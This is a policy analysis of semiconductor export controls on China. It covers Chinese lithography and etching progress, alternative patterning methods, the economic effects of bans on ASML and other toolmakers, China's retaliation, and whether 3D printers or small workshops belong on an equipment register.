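These sales don't prove that the machines are good enough for 7 nm chips, since Chinese fabs mostly make older chips. The memory maker YMTC is better evidence, because the deep holes in its flash chips are hard to etch. About half of YMTC's equipment came from American suppliers before the 2022 US restrictions, and the company is now moving towards fabs with mostly Chinese machines, according to TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). In March 2026, however, the heads of YMTC and Naura and a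 co-founder of SMIC called the Chinese equipment industry "small, fragmented, and weak".

Controls on etching and deposition machines are therefore likely to become ineffective before controls on the other equipment types in the association's figures. Controls on ion implanters, which SMIC once called its bottleneck, may follow. The Chinese company Hwatsing showed an ion implanter at a trade fair in October 2026, according to VietTimes' *Trung Quốc hé lộ “trái tim” của cỗ máy EUV*.

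The 18% figure for lithography overstates China's capability, because most of those machines are for older chips or packaging. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* estimates that domestic lithography meets only about 1% of China's needs. A December 2025 rule requires fabs to buy at least half their equipment in China, but Samsung and SK Hynix got one-year waivers that let their Chinese fabs keep importing DUV machines.

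### Five immersion scanners, and a plan for twenty

Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company founded in 2023, leads China's effort to replace ASML's immersion scanners. It has absorbed teams from Yuliangsheng, whose prototype SMIC began testing in 2025, and from Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), the older state lithography company. *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says* (Potkin) reports a plan for about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. The customers are SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT. According to DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026), Aishengna had delivered the first five by the end of July.

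In validation, a fab runs test wafers to find out whether the machine is accurate and reliable enough for production. Aishengna has not published its scanner's speed or overlay. Analysts at JP Morgan pointed out that a handful of machines proves little about high-volume manufacturing, where a scanner has to stay accurate over thousands of wafer runs.

Aishengna's production is also small. ASML sells about 130 immersion scanners a year, and China has recently bought about 90 of them. Aishengna's five scanners would replace about 6% of those imports, and twenty would replace 22%, even if each worked as well as ASML's. According to Tom's Hardware, many critical parts still come from Japan, and late deliveries held production to five. James (2026), in *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*, reports that Chinese companies supply less than 1% of the photoresist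 for immersion lithography. A Chinese scanner would therefore still depend on imported chemicals.

How long the rest will take is disputed. The AI Futures Project bases its forecast on ASML's history, in two ways:

- **By industry.** Thirty years passed between the first DUV research machine in 1988 and TSMC's 7 nm production in 2018. SMEE started in 2002, so the same gap leads to 2032. Starting instead from each company's first commercial DUV machine, 1991 for ASML and 2011 for SMEE, leads to 2038.
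- **By product.** The Yuliangsheng prototype of 2025 resembles ASML's machines of 2007. ASML's customers needed another 8 to 11 years to get to 7 nm, which leads to 2033–2036.

UBS's estimate of two to five years looks far more optimistic, but it is for high-volume production of immersion scanners, which could be machines for 28 nm chips, while the AI Futures Project is forecasting large-scale 7 nm production. China could plausibly meet UBS's date and still be years from making 7 nm chips at scale. The history is also a weak guide because its one main example is ASML, which had to work out things that Chinese engineers can now look up or learn by taking a scanner apart.

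SMEE's record is a reason for caution. It earned about $50 million from an early DUV machine before dropping it for lack of interest. In December 2023, one of its shareholders claimed online that SMEE had developed a 28 nm machine, but the post soon disappeared. The AI Futures Project recommends ignoring announcements and watching whether fabs use the machines in production.

### The EUV prototype in Shenzhen

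In December 2025, Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* revealed a secret EUV programme in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen. A team that included former ASML engineers had finished a prototype early that year. The prototype filled nearly a whole factory floor because the team had failed to match the size of ASML's machine and built a much larger one to get more power. It generated EUV light but had not made a working chip.

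Its main weakness was the optics. The team couldn't get mirrors like Zeiss's. A state institute in Changchun had managed to feed the light into the optical system, but the optics still needed a lot of work. Many of the parts were foreign. The team salvaged some from old ASML machines and bought others second-hand, sometimes through intermediaries that hid the buyer. It also used restricted components from Nikon and Canon. This is a good argument for keeping scrapped machines and their main parts on a register, since a register that dropped scanners when they left the fab wouldn't cover this trade.

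The government wanted working chips from the prototype by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Most of the account comes from two unnamed people. CNAS responded by warning that Beijing has often overstated its progress in chip equipment. That warning is fair for official announcements, but this project was secret, and recruits worked under false names.

Later news has added detail but has not changed this assessment much. In October 2026, the Huawei executive Richard Yu confirmed that China was developing EUV lithography but gave no date, according to *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026). That month the start-up Langdao Silex exhibited a light source that it says produces more than 15 watts, though the source was switched off. ASML's first sources for volume production, in 2018 and 2019, produced about 250 watts (The Vanguard USA's *Langdao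 Silex claims a 15W EUV source, far below ASML's*). At 15 watts, an exposure would take about seventeen times as long. The real gap is probably larger, because Langdao seems to measure its light at the plasma, before the mirrors absorb much of it.

Another start-up, EUVIC Optics, raised about $7 million in November. Its chief executive says its prototype light source can already help inspect chips for defects and develop photoresists (*На пути к передовому китайскому литографу* (2026)). Both uses need much less power than a scanner. The highest power that Tom's Hardware lists for a Chinese source is about 100 watts, from a group in Harbin, compared with about 600 watts for ASML's current machines.

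It is easy to confuse a prototype with a production machine, or a production machine with output at scale. The table keeps them apart.

| | Prototype | Working production machine | Output at scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV | In tests at SMIC since 2025 | Five machines in validation; production use planned from 2027 | 2028–2031 (UBS); 2032–2038 for 7 nm (AI Futures Project) |
| EUV | Makes light; first chips due in 2028 (official) or 2030 (insiders) | None | 2037–2044 (AI Futures Project); not within ten years (UBS) |

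ASML needed about 18 years to get from its first working EUV prototype in 2001 to the first commercial chips made with EUV in 2019. China should be quicker because it knows which approach worked, such as using tin instead of xenon, which ASML tried first, as the fuel for the light source. But ASML could test its machines with TSMC, Intel and Samsung, which were the best chipmakers in the world and paid for some of the work. China's SMIC has less experience, and export controls deny it some of the other equipment it would need to test an EUV scanner properly.

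### Other ways to print fine patterns

A company that can't make or buy an EUV scanner might try to print the same patterns another way. Several methods already produce small enough features, but making enough chips with few enough faults remains difficult.

Nanoimprint lithography presses a template into liquid resist and hardens the resist with ultraviolet light. Canon sells a nanoimprint machine with a stated resolution of 14 nanometres, finer than a single immersion exposure can achieve. Canon has reported roughly 80 to 100 wafers an hour from four linked stations, about a third of the output of one immersion scanner. But the template touches the wafer, so a stray particle can spoil the pattern and damage the template for every later print. In the late 2010s, Canon and its partner Toshiba were reporting on the order of one defect per square centimetre. An H100 covers about eight square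 centimetres, so if every defect were fatal, only about 0.03% of such chips would survive a single layer at that rate. Memory chips can tolerate more faults because they have spare cells, so nanoimprint could be useful for memory well before it is useful for AI processors.

Electron-beam machines draw the pattern directly in the resist and can write lines under 10 nanometres wide. They need no mask, so they are good for research and for making the masks that scanners use. They are too slow for volume production, even before defects become a limit. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* explains that the beam has to cross the wafer point by point, while a scanner projects a whole pattern. If a beam carries 10 billionths of an ampere, the resist needs 100 millionths of a coulomb per square centimetre, and the pattern covers half of a 300-millimetre wafer, one layer takes about 40 days. An immersion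 scanner exposes a wafer in 13 seconds. Using many beams at once helps, but Mapper, a Dutch company that tried to build a production machine this way, went bankrupt in 2018.

X-rays have shorter wavelengths than EUV, and researchers tried them for lithography in the 1990s. An American start-up called Substrate has revived the idea and in 2025 showed images of features about 12 nanometres across. Speed and defect rates across thousands of wafers are hard to judge from images of test patterns. The AI Futures Project considers the company's plan more speculative than the new EUV light sources.

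Those new sources would keep the EUV scanner and replace the part that makes the light. The American company xLight wants to use a particle accelerator to drive a free-electron laser and send its light into ASML's machines. The US government signed a non-binding letter in December 2025 to invest up to $150 million, and xLight plans to start using a prototype in Albany in 2028, according to NIST, the American standards institute. Researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing have a different design that uses an accelerator ring 100 to 150 metres around. Neither source has yet run a production scanner, so there are no figures for speed or defects. The resolution would still depend on the scanner's optics.

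A list that named only EUV and immersion DUV scanners would not cover nanoimprint, electron-beam or X-ray machines. The Wassenaar Arrangement, under which 42 countries coordinate their controls on sensitive goods, avoids this gap by describing what a machine can do. Its list includes imprint machines that can make features of 45 nanometres or less, fine electron-beam writers, and optical or X-ray scanners with a wavelength below 193 nanometres. An accelerator sold as a separate light source could still escape the controls unless the list covered it as a component. Export lists also don't restrict an accelerator that China builds at home, although its ring would be large enough to be hard to hide from satellites.

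Huawei wants to make advanced chips without ASML's best machines by stacking circuits in layers instead of shrinking them. It aims to match the density of a 1.4 nm process by 2031, but it has released no independent performance data, and stacked layers trap heat (Jacobs, in *Huawei says it can build 1.4nm chips without ASML's most advanced machines*). Because this approach uses scanners that China already owns, controls would have to cover the machines that join the layers.

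### Do bans speed up Chinese toolmakers?

ASML and the Dutch government argue that stricter controls would hasten the competition they are supposed to prevent. Roger Dassen, ASML's finance chief, said in October 2026 that limits on immersion scanners "might slow down China, but it's not going to stop" it from building its own (The Vanguard USA's *ASML CFO says MATCH Act bill would backfire on China*). ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said that Chinese customers have little reason to develop alternatives while they can buy from ASML. Both men want to keep selling to China, but the mechanism they describe is real. As long as a Chinese fab can get an ASML scanner, it would lose output by choosing a worse Chinese one, so the Chinese toolmaker loses the sale and the chance to learn what goes wrong in production.

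CNAS replies that China has pursued its own chip industry for over a decade and that new restrictions won't change this goal. The history supports this. China set up SMEE in 2002 to build DUV scanners, started another lithography push in 2008, and made EUV a national goal in 2015. *Using Targeted Industrial Policy to Address National Security Implications of Chinese Chips* (Gao, Yockey and Chertouh, 2025) reports that state funds have put more than $40 billion into older-generation chips since 2014.

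But wanting an equipment industry doesn't guarantee customers for it, and sales changed quickly around the time of the October 2022 controls.

| Measure | Before or around the 2022 controls | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Local share of the Chinese equipment market | 6% in 2020; under 10% in 2021 | 14% in 2023; over 25% in 2026 |
| Naura's revenue | 6 billion yuan in 2020 | 27 billion yuan in nine months of 2025 |
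| Chinese spending with the five leading foreign toolmakers | About $23 billion in 2022 | $38 billion in 2024 |

The first row combines figures from the House committee and Bernstein, so only the direction of the change is reliable. After two decades of government support, local toolmakers had less than a tenth of their home market, but they then roughly tripled their share in five years. Some of this growth would have happened anyway, because Naura was already growing and Beijing was paying for new fabs. YMTC's switch is harder to explain without the controls, since it followed the loss of its American suppliers.

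Foreign toolmakers' sales to China rose by two-thirds in two years, as the last row shows, so controls did not simply push buyers towards Chinese machines. Chinese fabs were spending enough for both foreign and Chinese toolmakers to grow, and many fabs were stockpiling. Foreign sales may now fall. Goldman Sachs expects Chinese fabs to spend about $44 billion on equipment in 2026. If local firms get a quarter of that, about $33 billion remains for all foreign toolmakers, which is less than just five of them sold there in 2024.

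Even China's EUV programme is poor evidence that controls make no difference. The goal dates from 2015, but the drive to recruit foreign-trained chip engineers began in 2019, the year the Netherlands stopped ASML's first EUV delivery. Huawei took on its central role around 2021, after losing access to TSMC. The controls probably sped China up. CNAS's reply shows only that China would have tried without them.

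A ban can speed up China's development of replacements and still leave it with fewer machines for years. Suppose ASML's sales of immersion scanners to China stopped at the end of 2026, and Aishengna made 20 in 2027 and doubled its output every year. China would gain 140 scanners by the end of 2029, compared with 270 if it had kept importing 90 a year. Aishengna's annual output would pass the lost imports in 2030, and the total number of scanners China had gained would catch up in 2031. Doubling every year is optimistic for a company that still imports critical parts, and each of its scanners would probably print fewer good chips than ASML's. If the AI Futures Project is right about 7 nm production, the delay would last well into the 2030s. If UBS's dates also hold for 7 nm, the ban might delay China by only a few years, and ASML might lose the Chinese market permanently.

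John Moolenaar, who chairs the House China committee, thinks ASML will lose the Chinese market whatever Washington does. He told a Dutch newspaper that Beijing would use ASML's machines to build its own industry and eventually push the company out, according to IO+. CSIS also expects Chinese competition, but it would use the years before then to keep China dependent on Western equipment, while Moolenaar wants to hold China back.

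### What the toolmakers would lose

China's share of ASML's equipment sales rose from about 15% in 2022 to a peak of 41% in 2024. It fell to 14% in the second quarter of 2026, then rose to 23% in the third. China's share of ASML's total revenue, which also includes servicing, was 27% in 2025, and ASML expects it to be about 20% in 2026.

Suri (2026) estimates in *The US’ Unprecedented Threat to Foreign Semiconductor Firms* that the MATCH Act could cost ASML up to $8 billion in Chinese revenue. IO+ gives $9 billion. Either would be most of what ASML earns in China, of which servicing makes up only $1–1.5 billion. IO+ also reports Dassen's warning that a full servicing ban could cut revenue by 14–15%. That is far more than ASML earns from servicing in China, so his figure probably includes lost sales of new machines.

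Hindustan Times points out that Chinese sales help pay for the research that keeps Western toolmakers ahead. ASML spent €4.7 billion on research in 2025, when it earned nearly €9 billion in China, so a sudden loss of those sales would hurt. But its sales elsewhere are growing quickly. ASML's revenue was €32.7 billion in 2025, and it expects €44–45 billion in 2026. If China accounts for 20% of that, sales outside China will have grown by almost €12 billion in a year, more than ASML earned in China in 2025. If ASML can sell every scanner it makes, a ban mostly changes who gets them. The argument that Chinese sales are needed to fund research will become much stronger if the AI boom fades.

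Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron have less room than ASML to lose Chinese sales, because they get a larger share of their revenue from China and face stronger Chinese competitors in etching and deposition. Applied Materials already expected to lose $600–710 million of Chinese revenue in its 2026 financial year. Each of the five big toolmakers also more than doubled the share of its worldwide revenue that came from Chinese state-owned firms between 2022 and 2024, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future*.

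All these losses come from refusing sales or servicing. A register that only recorded machines would create paperwork for the toolmakers and perhaps drive away a few wary customers.

### Ordinary chips would become scarcer

China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28 nm chips, which go into cars and consumer electronics, using the same DUV scanners that can print AI processors. A ban on new scanners would keep those fabs from expanding much but wouldn't close them. Ending maintenance would be worse because it would reduce their existing output. IO+ reports that yields would suffer within 12 to 18 months.

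Memory chips are the more urgent worry. Their prices rose about 90% in the first quarter of 2026, according to CSIS, as AI data centres bought up supply. Buyers were counting on CXMT and YMTC to supply more. A ban on servicing would affect both companies quickly, but a ban on sales would take time because they have reportedly stockpiled enough scanners for three years of expansion.

Chinese trade figures suggest that the chip market is already tight. The value of China's chip exports roughly doubled in the first eight months of 2026, to $257 billion, but the average price per chip rose 96%, according to *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*, a report in the state newspaper Global Times. The number of chips exported therefore grew by only about 4%. Part of the price rise may reflect a shift to more expensive chips, but there is little sign of spare supply to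 replace what a servicing ban would remove.

In early 2025, Gao and colleagues had the opposite fear. They expected subsidised Chinese chips to flood the market, drive Western makers out of business and leave America dependent on China. On that view, slower growth in Chinese fabs is a benefit. Both arguments can be right at different times, because cheap Chinese chips hurt rival producers during a glut but help everyone else during a shortage, such as the one under way when the MATCH Act came up for debate.

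### China's retaliation

China has responded to chip controls by restricting materials that other countries struggle to get elsewhere. It produces nearly all the world's raw gallium, which goes into radar and power electronics, and processes about 90% of the world's rare earths, which go into strong magnets.

| Date | What China did | What came just before |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Announced export licences for gallium and germanium | The Netherlands published its controls on immersion scanners |
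| December 2024 | Banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the US | BIS issued its largest set of equipment controls a day earlier |
| October 2025 | Announced much wider controls on rare earths | BIS extended its controls to affiliates of listed companies |
| October 2025 | Blocked exports from the Chinese plants of Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker | The Dutch government took control of Nexperia from its Chinese owner |
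| April 2026 | Adopted rules that combine its export controls and anti-sanctions powers | Members of Congress introduced the MATCH Act |

The timing alone doesn't prove that each step was a response to the one before, and the April 2026 rules were probably being prepared before the bill appeared. The 2025 rare-earth controls were also part of a wider fight over tariffs. But Beijing won the one-year pause in the affiliates rule by suspending the controls in November 2025.

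The Nexperia dispute involved simple, cheap components, not advanced chips, yet losing them shut down Honda factories in Mexico, according to CSIS. The dispute is a warning for the Netherlands in particular, because under the MATCH Act the US government would decide on the controls but the Dutch government would probably face much of the retaliation.

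## What 3D printers and small chip workshops can make

Chinese toolmakers are trying to copy the chipmaking machines they can't buy, but a restricted buyer might instead try to do without them. A 3D printer, which builds an object layer by layer from a digital file, could in principle print a chip or parts for chipmaking equipment. Hobbyists and universities also make simple chips with much more modest tools than commercial fabs use. If any of these methods could produce AI chips, a register of scanners would have a serious gap.

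### Logic gates made of plastic

The cheapest 3D printers melt a plastic filament and squeeze it through a nozzle. *Semiconductor-free, monolithically 3D-printed logic gates and resettable fuses* (Cañada and Velásquez-García, 2024) reports the first logic gates printed entirely this way. A logic gate combines electrical ones and zeros, normally with silicon transistors, but the printed gates contain no silicon or other semiconductor.

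The two MIT researchers printed narrow traces of polylactic acid, a common biodegradable plastic, filled with copper particles. A strong current heats a trace and sharply raises its resistance. The resistance drops back when the trace cools, so the trace can work as a switch. The researchers suspect the heat spreads the copper particles apart, but according to MIT (2024), they can't yet explain why plastics filled with carbon or graphene didn't behave the same way.

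The printed switches showed no wear after 4,000 cycles, which is good enough for turning a motor on and off, but a modern processor gets through that many in a few millionths of a second. They are also slow because they have to heat up and cool down, which takes seconds rather than nanoseconds, according to Hackaday's *MIT Demonstrates Fully 3D Printed Active Electronic Components* (2025).

Each printed switch is a few hundred micrometres across. MIT compares this with transistors of a few nanometres, a figure closer to a node name than to a measurement. An H100 has about 80 billion transistors on roughly eight square centimetres, so each takes up, on average, a square about 100 nanometres on a side, including the gaps around it. A printed switch 300 micrometres across takes up nine million times that area, and 80 billion of them would cover 7,200 square metres, about the size of a football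 pitch. Each switch would also be roughly a billion times slower than a transistor.

A better plastic printer is unlikely to make switches as small as those on advanced chips, because the physics of squeezing out filament and the material itself both limit how small they can be. The MIT group isn't really trying to do this, and its later work went into printing other kinds of device on the same cheap hardware. *Additive Manufacturing of Electrical Machines and Electronic Devices*, a 2025 thesis by Cañada Pérez-Sala, describes a modified desktop printer with parts that cost less than $4,000. *Fully 3D-Printed electric motor manufactured via multi-modal, multi-material extrusion* (Cañada, Bigelow and Velásquez-García, January 2026) reports a motor that needed only magnetising after printing.

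### Metal from a charged nozzle

Some printers make much finer lines by pulling liquid out of the nozzle with an electric field. Charge gathers at the tip of the liquid and draws it into a cone, which releases very fine droplets. The nozzle's opening can be as narrow as 100 nanometres.

Instead of using ink, one version dissolves a piece of metal into charged atoms and sprays them onto a surface, where they pick up electrons and become solid metal again. Researchers have made copper lines less than 100 nanometres wide this way, according to *Recent Advances in 3D Printed Electrodes*, a 2025 review. *Electrohydrodynamic printing technology*, a 2026 review, puts the limit for stable stacking at 50 nanometres. A related method deposits metal inside a tiny bridge of liquid between the nozzle and the surface. *Droplet-Confined Electroplating for Nanoscale Additive Manufacturing* reports structures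 smaller than 40 nanometres made with this method.

These sizes are within a factor of three of the 18-nanometre metal lines in the roadmap for the 7 nm node. But metal lines are only the wiring, and a transistor also needs a semiconductor and an insulator, correctly placed and with clean boundaries between the materials. Nydegger, Gallivan and colleagues (2026), in *Nanodroplet-Confined Electroplating Enables Submicron Printing of Metals and Oxide Ceramics*, write that existing printing techniques at this scale can't combine all three materials. Their printer at ETH Zürich deposits both metals and metal oxides and can switch between materials as it prints. This is progress towards printing a whole device, but it is still very far from printing billions of them.

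### Plastic hardened by two photons

Two-photon lithography makes the finest plastic structures. The printer focuses very short laser pulses inside a liquid resin that is transparent to the light. The resin starts to harden only where a molecule absorbs two photons at once. The chance of that rises with the square of the light's intensity, so the resin hardens almost only at the focus. The printer moves the focus to draw a solid shape inside the liquid.

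The resin also hardens only above a threshold of light, and any spot that receives less washes away with the rest of the liquid. By staying just above the threshold, a printer can make a line much thinner than the spot of light that drew it. Typical features are about 200 nanometres wide, according to Stavrou, Loukakos and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Two-Photon Lithography*. One group has made lines of 20 nanometres by using extra light to stop the resin hardening at the edges.

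How closely a printer can pack lines matters more for a chip than the width of a single line. In *Grayscale projection two-photon lithography using sub-diffraction motifs*, Kim and Saha (2026) printed wires as thin as 55 nanometres, but their spots of light were about 830 nanometres wide, and wires drawn too close together merge. An immersion scanner can print 38-nanometre lines with 38-nanometre gaps.

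Working near the threshold also makes the width hard to control. Stavrou and colleagues calculate that a spot 3% too bright delivers about 6% more dose, which can change the width of a fine feature by 19%. An experiment with many spots at once produced variations of about 20%. Thin lines in a microscopic lattice can tolerate that, but a chip probably can't, because its billions of transistors have to switch together.

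Printing speed has improved much more than how closely features can be packed. Two-photon printing stayed in the laboratory for two decades because most printers drew one point at a time. Kim and Saha's printer projects up to 15,836 spots with each laser pulse and fires 5,000 pulses a second. They report 1.7 billion voxels (three-dimensional pixels) a second, but this figure counts all the smallest features that could fit inside each spot. Counting each spot once gives 79 million a second, which is slower than a 49-beam printer from 2024.

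The projector could also do a scanner's job by hardening a pattern in resist on a silicon wafer, though a second-hand scanner would do it better. Each pulse covers about a hundredth of a square millimetre, so at full speed the printer could expose one layer of a 300-millimetre wafer in about 24 minutes, compared with 13 seconds for an immersion scanner. With spots this wide, the chips would be roughly as dense as those of the late 1980s, and the owner would still need the rest of a fab's equipment.

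| Method | Material | Finest feature | What it has made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melted plastic | Plastic filled with copper | A few hundred micrometres | Slow logic gates |
| Charged nozzle | Metals and some metal oxides | About 40–100 nanometres | Wires and electrodes |
| Two-photon printing | Mainly plastics | 20–55 nanometres; typically about 200 | Lenses, lattices, tiny moving parts |
| 7 nm fab | Silicon, metals and insulators | 15–18 nanometres | Chips with billions of transistors |

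Researchers can print transistors from materials other than silicon. A team at KTH, a university in Stockholm, adapted a 3D microprinter to make them for bioelectronics, according to Digital Futures. *Additive Manufacturing of Organic Electrochemical Transistors* (Granelli, 2025) reviews a type that works in liquid, which is useful for sensors in contact with the body. Uneven films and the difficulty of combining many devices still limit these transistors.

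The closest thing to a printed AI processor is a one-square-millimetre optical element described by Stavrou and colleagues. It has no transistors, but uses four million "optical neurons", tiny features that redirect light, to work as a neural network for recognising images. A two-photon printer made it in 15 minutes. However, its pattern is fixed once the resin hardens. Someone has to train the network on ordinary chips first, and the element can't then be reprogrammed to train or run a large model.

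### Printed parts inside chipmaking equipment

Companies that build chipmaking equipment already use metal 3D printers to make parts for it. ASML, Applied Materials, Lam Research and Nikon all improve their equipment this way, according to Texas A&M Engineering's *Technology in 3D* (2024). ASML has used metal-printed parts in its products for more than a decade, according to the trade article *Melotte Partners with amsight and Additive Center to Reduce CT Scanning*.

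Many of the parts carry gas or liquid, and a printer can build curved channels for them inside a solid block, while a drill can only make straight holes. The American toolmaker Veeco bought a printer that melts metal powder with 12 lasers, and it plans to make gas delivery systems, heat exchangers and manifolds, the blocks that split one flow into several (*Veeco Buys NXG XII 600 Metal 3D Printer for Semiconductor Applications*). TRUMPF, which supplies lasers for ASML's EUV machines, also promotes printed manifolds for water and gas lines. Norsk Titanium prints larger parts, including 80-kilogram titanium pieces that it says go into ASML's lithography system, according to *Norsk 3D Prints Titanium Parts for Semiconductor Market*. These come out close to their final shape, and a machine shop finishes them.

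The figures on how much printing helps come mostly from companies that sell printers. 3D Systems' *Increasing Performance, Productivity and Reliability* claims that one printed manifold can replace an assembly of more than 20 parts and that printing can halve a part's weight. EOS's *3D Printing for Semiconductors* reports a redesigned cooling plate with a 30% lower peak temperature.

3D Systems' *Improve Surface Temperatures and Thermal Gradients, while Reducing Time Constraints* reports that printed cooling channels in the wafer table, which holds the wafer during exposure, cut temperature differences across the table from 13.8 to 2.3 thousandths of a degree. These small differences matter because silicon expands when it warms. A 300-millimetre wafer grows by about 11 nanometres if it warms by the larger amount and about 2 if it warms by the smaller. For comparison, the first Dutch controls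 on immersion scanners set their alignment cut-off at 1.5 nanometres. Scanners can measure and correct some of this expansion, so the real benefit is probably smaller than these figures suggest.

Toolmakers could mostly still make these parts without a 3D printer. 3D Systems itself says a printed wafer table takes one week, compared with about 12 weeks for one that a workshop machines and brazes together. A toolmaker without a printer would wait longer, accept a heavier part with more joints, and perhaps go back to an older design with simpler channels. A printer also doesn't help with the parts that are hardest to get. China's EUV prototype lacked mirrors as good as Zeiss's, while manifolds were not in short supply.

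Printers could matter more for repairs. If the MATCH Act cut off spare parts and a broken manifold stopped a scanner in a restricted fab, printing a copy in one week instead of waiting 12 would save about a fifth of that scanner's yearly output. But the fab would first need an accurate design, and the one week doesn't include development time. The fab could also avoid the delay by ordering machined spares in advance.

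### A chip fab in a garage

Sam Zeloof made his first chip, which had six transistors, in a garage in New Jersey in 2018, while still at high school. By his last year at college, he had made a chip with 100 transistors, each with a gate 10 micrometres long, using what he calls the same technology as Intel's first processor. In *Second IC*, Zeloof lists the equipment as a hotplate, a furnace, a microscope, a vacuum chamber and a lithography apparatus. By comparison, Intel said in 2017 that it would spend $7 billion to complete a plant for 7 nm chips, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The High School Student Who's Building His Own Integrated Circuits*.

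Zeloof's workshop still depended on industrial equipment. He bought 25 wafers on eBay for $45 with two difficult layers already on them. The first was the extremely thin insulating film under a transistor's gate, which is the most fragile layer in the chip. The second was the silicon for the gate itself, and depositing it usually requires silane, a toxic and explosive gas. Photoresist was the hardest chemical to get, because suppliers won't ship it to a home address.

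Zeloof had made 15 of the 100-transistor chips when he described them. At least one worked completely, and in at least two others about 80% of the transistors worked. One H100 has as many transistors as 800 million of these chips, a gap of nearly nine orders of magnitude. The gap in gate length is much smaller, between two and three orders of magnitude.

Faults are the main reason such a workshop can't make bigger chips. Suppose Zeloof improved his process until 999 of every 1,000 transistors worked. About 90% of his 100-transistor chips would then be perfect. Only 11% of chips with 2,200 transistors, the number he gives for Intel's first processor, would be perfect, and essentially none with 100,000 transistors would be. An AI chip can still work with some faulty cores switched off, but it needs a transistor failure rate many millions of times lower than one in 1,000. Commercial fabs reach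 that rate with clean air, pure chemicals, inspection machines and years of practice on the same process.

University laboratories have electron-beam writers that can draw features fine enough for 7 nm chips, and Zeloof converted an old electron microscope into a crude one at home. But these writers are too slow to make advanced chips in large numbers. With the beam current and resist from the earlier wafer example, writing one layer of an H100-sized chip takes about 11 hours. If the writer did only the dozen finest layers and older machines printed the rest, each chip would take five and a half days of writing, and 10,000 chips would take one writer about 150 years.

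A government could buy 150 writers and finish in a year, but it would also need all the other machines in a fab. A register that covered those machines would have a good chance of revealing the plant.

### Which printers belong on a register

A machine is worth listing if advanced chipmakers can't easily do without it and few enough exist to trace, as is the case with EUV scanners. Desktop plastic printers meet neither condition, since they can't make a useful processor and anyone can assemble a printer from cheap parts.

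Industrial metal printers are a harder case because they do make parts for scanners. But toolmakers have other ways to make most of those parts, and the same printers serve many other industries. In a study of printers and weapons, *The Challenge of Emerging Technologies to Non-Proliferation Efforts*, Brockmann and Kelley (2018) noted that a printer follows a build file, which someone can email, and that the same machine can make almost any shape. An entry for a metal printer would therefore show where it was but little about what it made. If a particular printed part became critical to scanners, listing that part would be more useful, as Al Ramiah and colleagues propose for lithography optics and lasers.

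Two-photon printers are the closest of today's 3D printers to chipmaking equipment, but they print mainly plastic and can't place lines close enough together to make advanced chips. There is no good reason to include any current 3D printer in a register of chipmaking equipment.

That could change, and speed may not be the main obstacle. If a two-photon printer kept today's speed of 79 million spots a second, shrank each spot to 20 nanometres, and could print every material in a chip, it would take about a month to print an H100-sized chip with 100 layers. About 800 of these printers could make 10,000 chips in a year, which would be expensive, but a government could afford it.

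The advances to watch for are therefore in combining materials and avoiding faults. A printer that could combine conductors, semiconductors and insulators at spacings below 100 nanometres to make a circuit with a million working transistors would be a strong reason to reconsider. An H100 has 80,000 times as many transistors, so governments would probably still have some time to act. A register that described machines by what they can do, as the Wassenaar list does, would cover such a printer even if nobody had classed it as chipmaking equipment.

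## How 3D printers are already regulated

Governments already regulate some 3D printers, but to control weapons rather than chips. The United States and the European Union license exports of certain industrial metal printers, which are expensive, sell in small numbers and can make parts for missiles and aircraft. New York and California have passed laws to stop cheap, mass-market printers from making guns. Comparing rules for such different markets helps to show when regulating a machine can work.

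### The American control on metal printers

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024) took effect on 6 September 2024. It added some metal 3D printers and their specially designed components to the American export control list as item 2B910. Exporters need a licence to ship either to any country unless an exemption applies.

A printer is on the list only if it meets all four conditions in the table. The table uses the Bureau of Industry and Security's corrected text from that December.

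| Feature | What the printer must have | What this leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Heat source | A laser, an electron beam or an electric arc | Printers that glue metal powder together for baking later |
| Atmosphere | Inert gas, or a vacuum of 100 pascals or less | Printers that work in open air |
| Sensors | A camera, heat sensor or similar instrument whose view moves with the beam | A fixed camera that watches the whole part |
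| Feedback | A system that uses the readings to change the settings or the beam's path during the build | Printers that only record the readings |

These printers build up a part by melting a small pool of metal and moving it along. If the pool gets too hot or too cold, it can leave a weak spot. A printer with feedback can correct the problem as it happens. Even a printer with a dozen lasers, like the one Veeco bought to make parts for chipmaking equipment, doesn't need a licence under 2B910 if it lacks this feedback.

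The entry also leaves out the printers that make the finest features, because two-photon printers print mainly plastic and charged-nozzle printers have no laser, electron beam or arc.

BIS gives a military reason for the control. Metal printers already make parts for aircraft, missiles and propulsion systems, and BIS expects more precise ones to enable military capabilities that standard machines can't. It doesn't mention chipmaking as a reason, even though the same rule covers some chipmaking equipment, including etching machines and EUV masks, under separate entries.

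Whether BIS grants a licence depends largely on the destination. BIS presumes approval for a group of mostly allied countries and denial for a second group that includes China and Russia. For all other countries, it decides case by case, considering whether the printer could add to the military potential of a country in the second group.

The rule also restricts sharing knowledge of how to design and build the printers. An American manufacturer generally needs a licence to share this knowledge with a newly hired Chinese engineer, even inside the United States. Employees who already had access could keep it. But these entries don't cover the build files for printed parts. A file for a missile part may need a licence because the part itself is controlled, while a file for an ordinary gas manifold probably doesn't need one.

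### Which countries have followed

American exporters don't need a licence to send these printers to countries with equivalent controls. Italy and the United Kingdom qualified on the first day, and Finland, Norway and the Netherlands had qualified by December 2024, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC) Eligible Items and Destinations* (2024). Germany, home of the printer maker EOS, qualified at that point for some etching equipment but not for printers.

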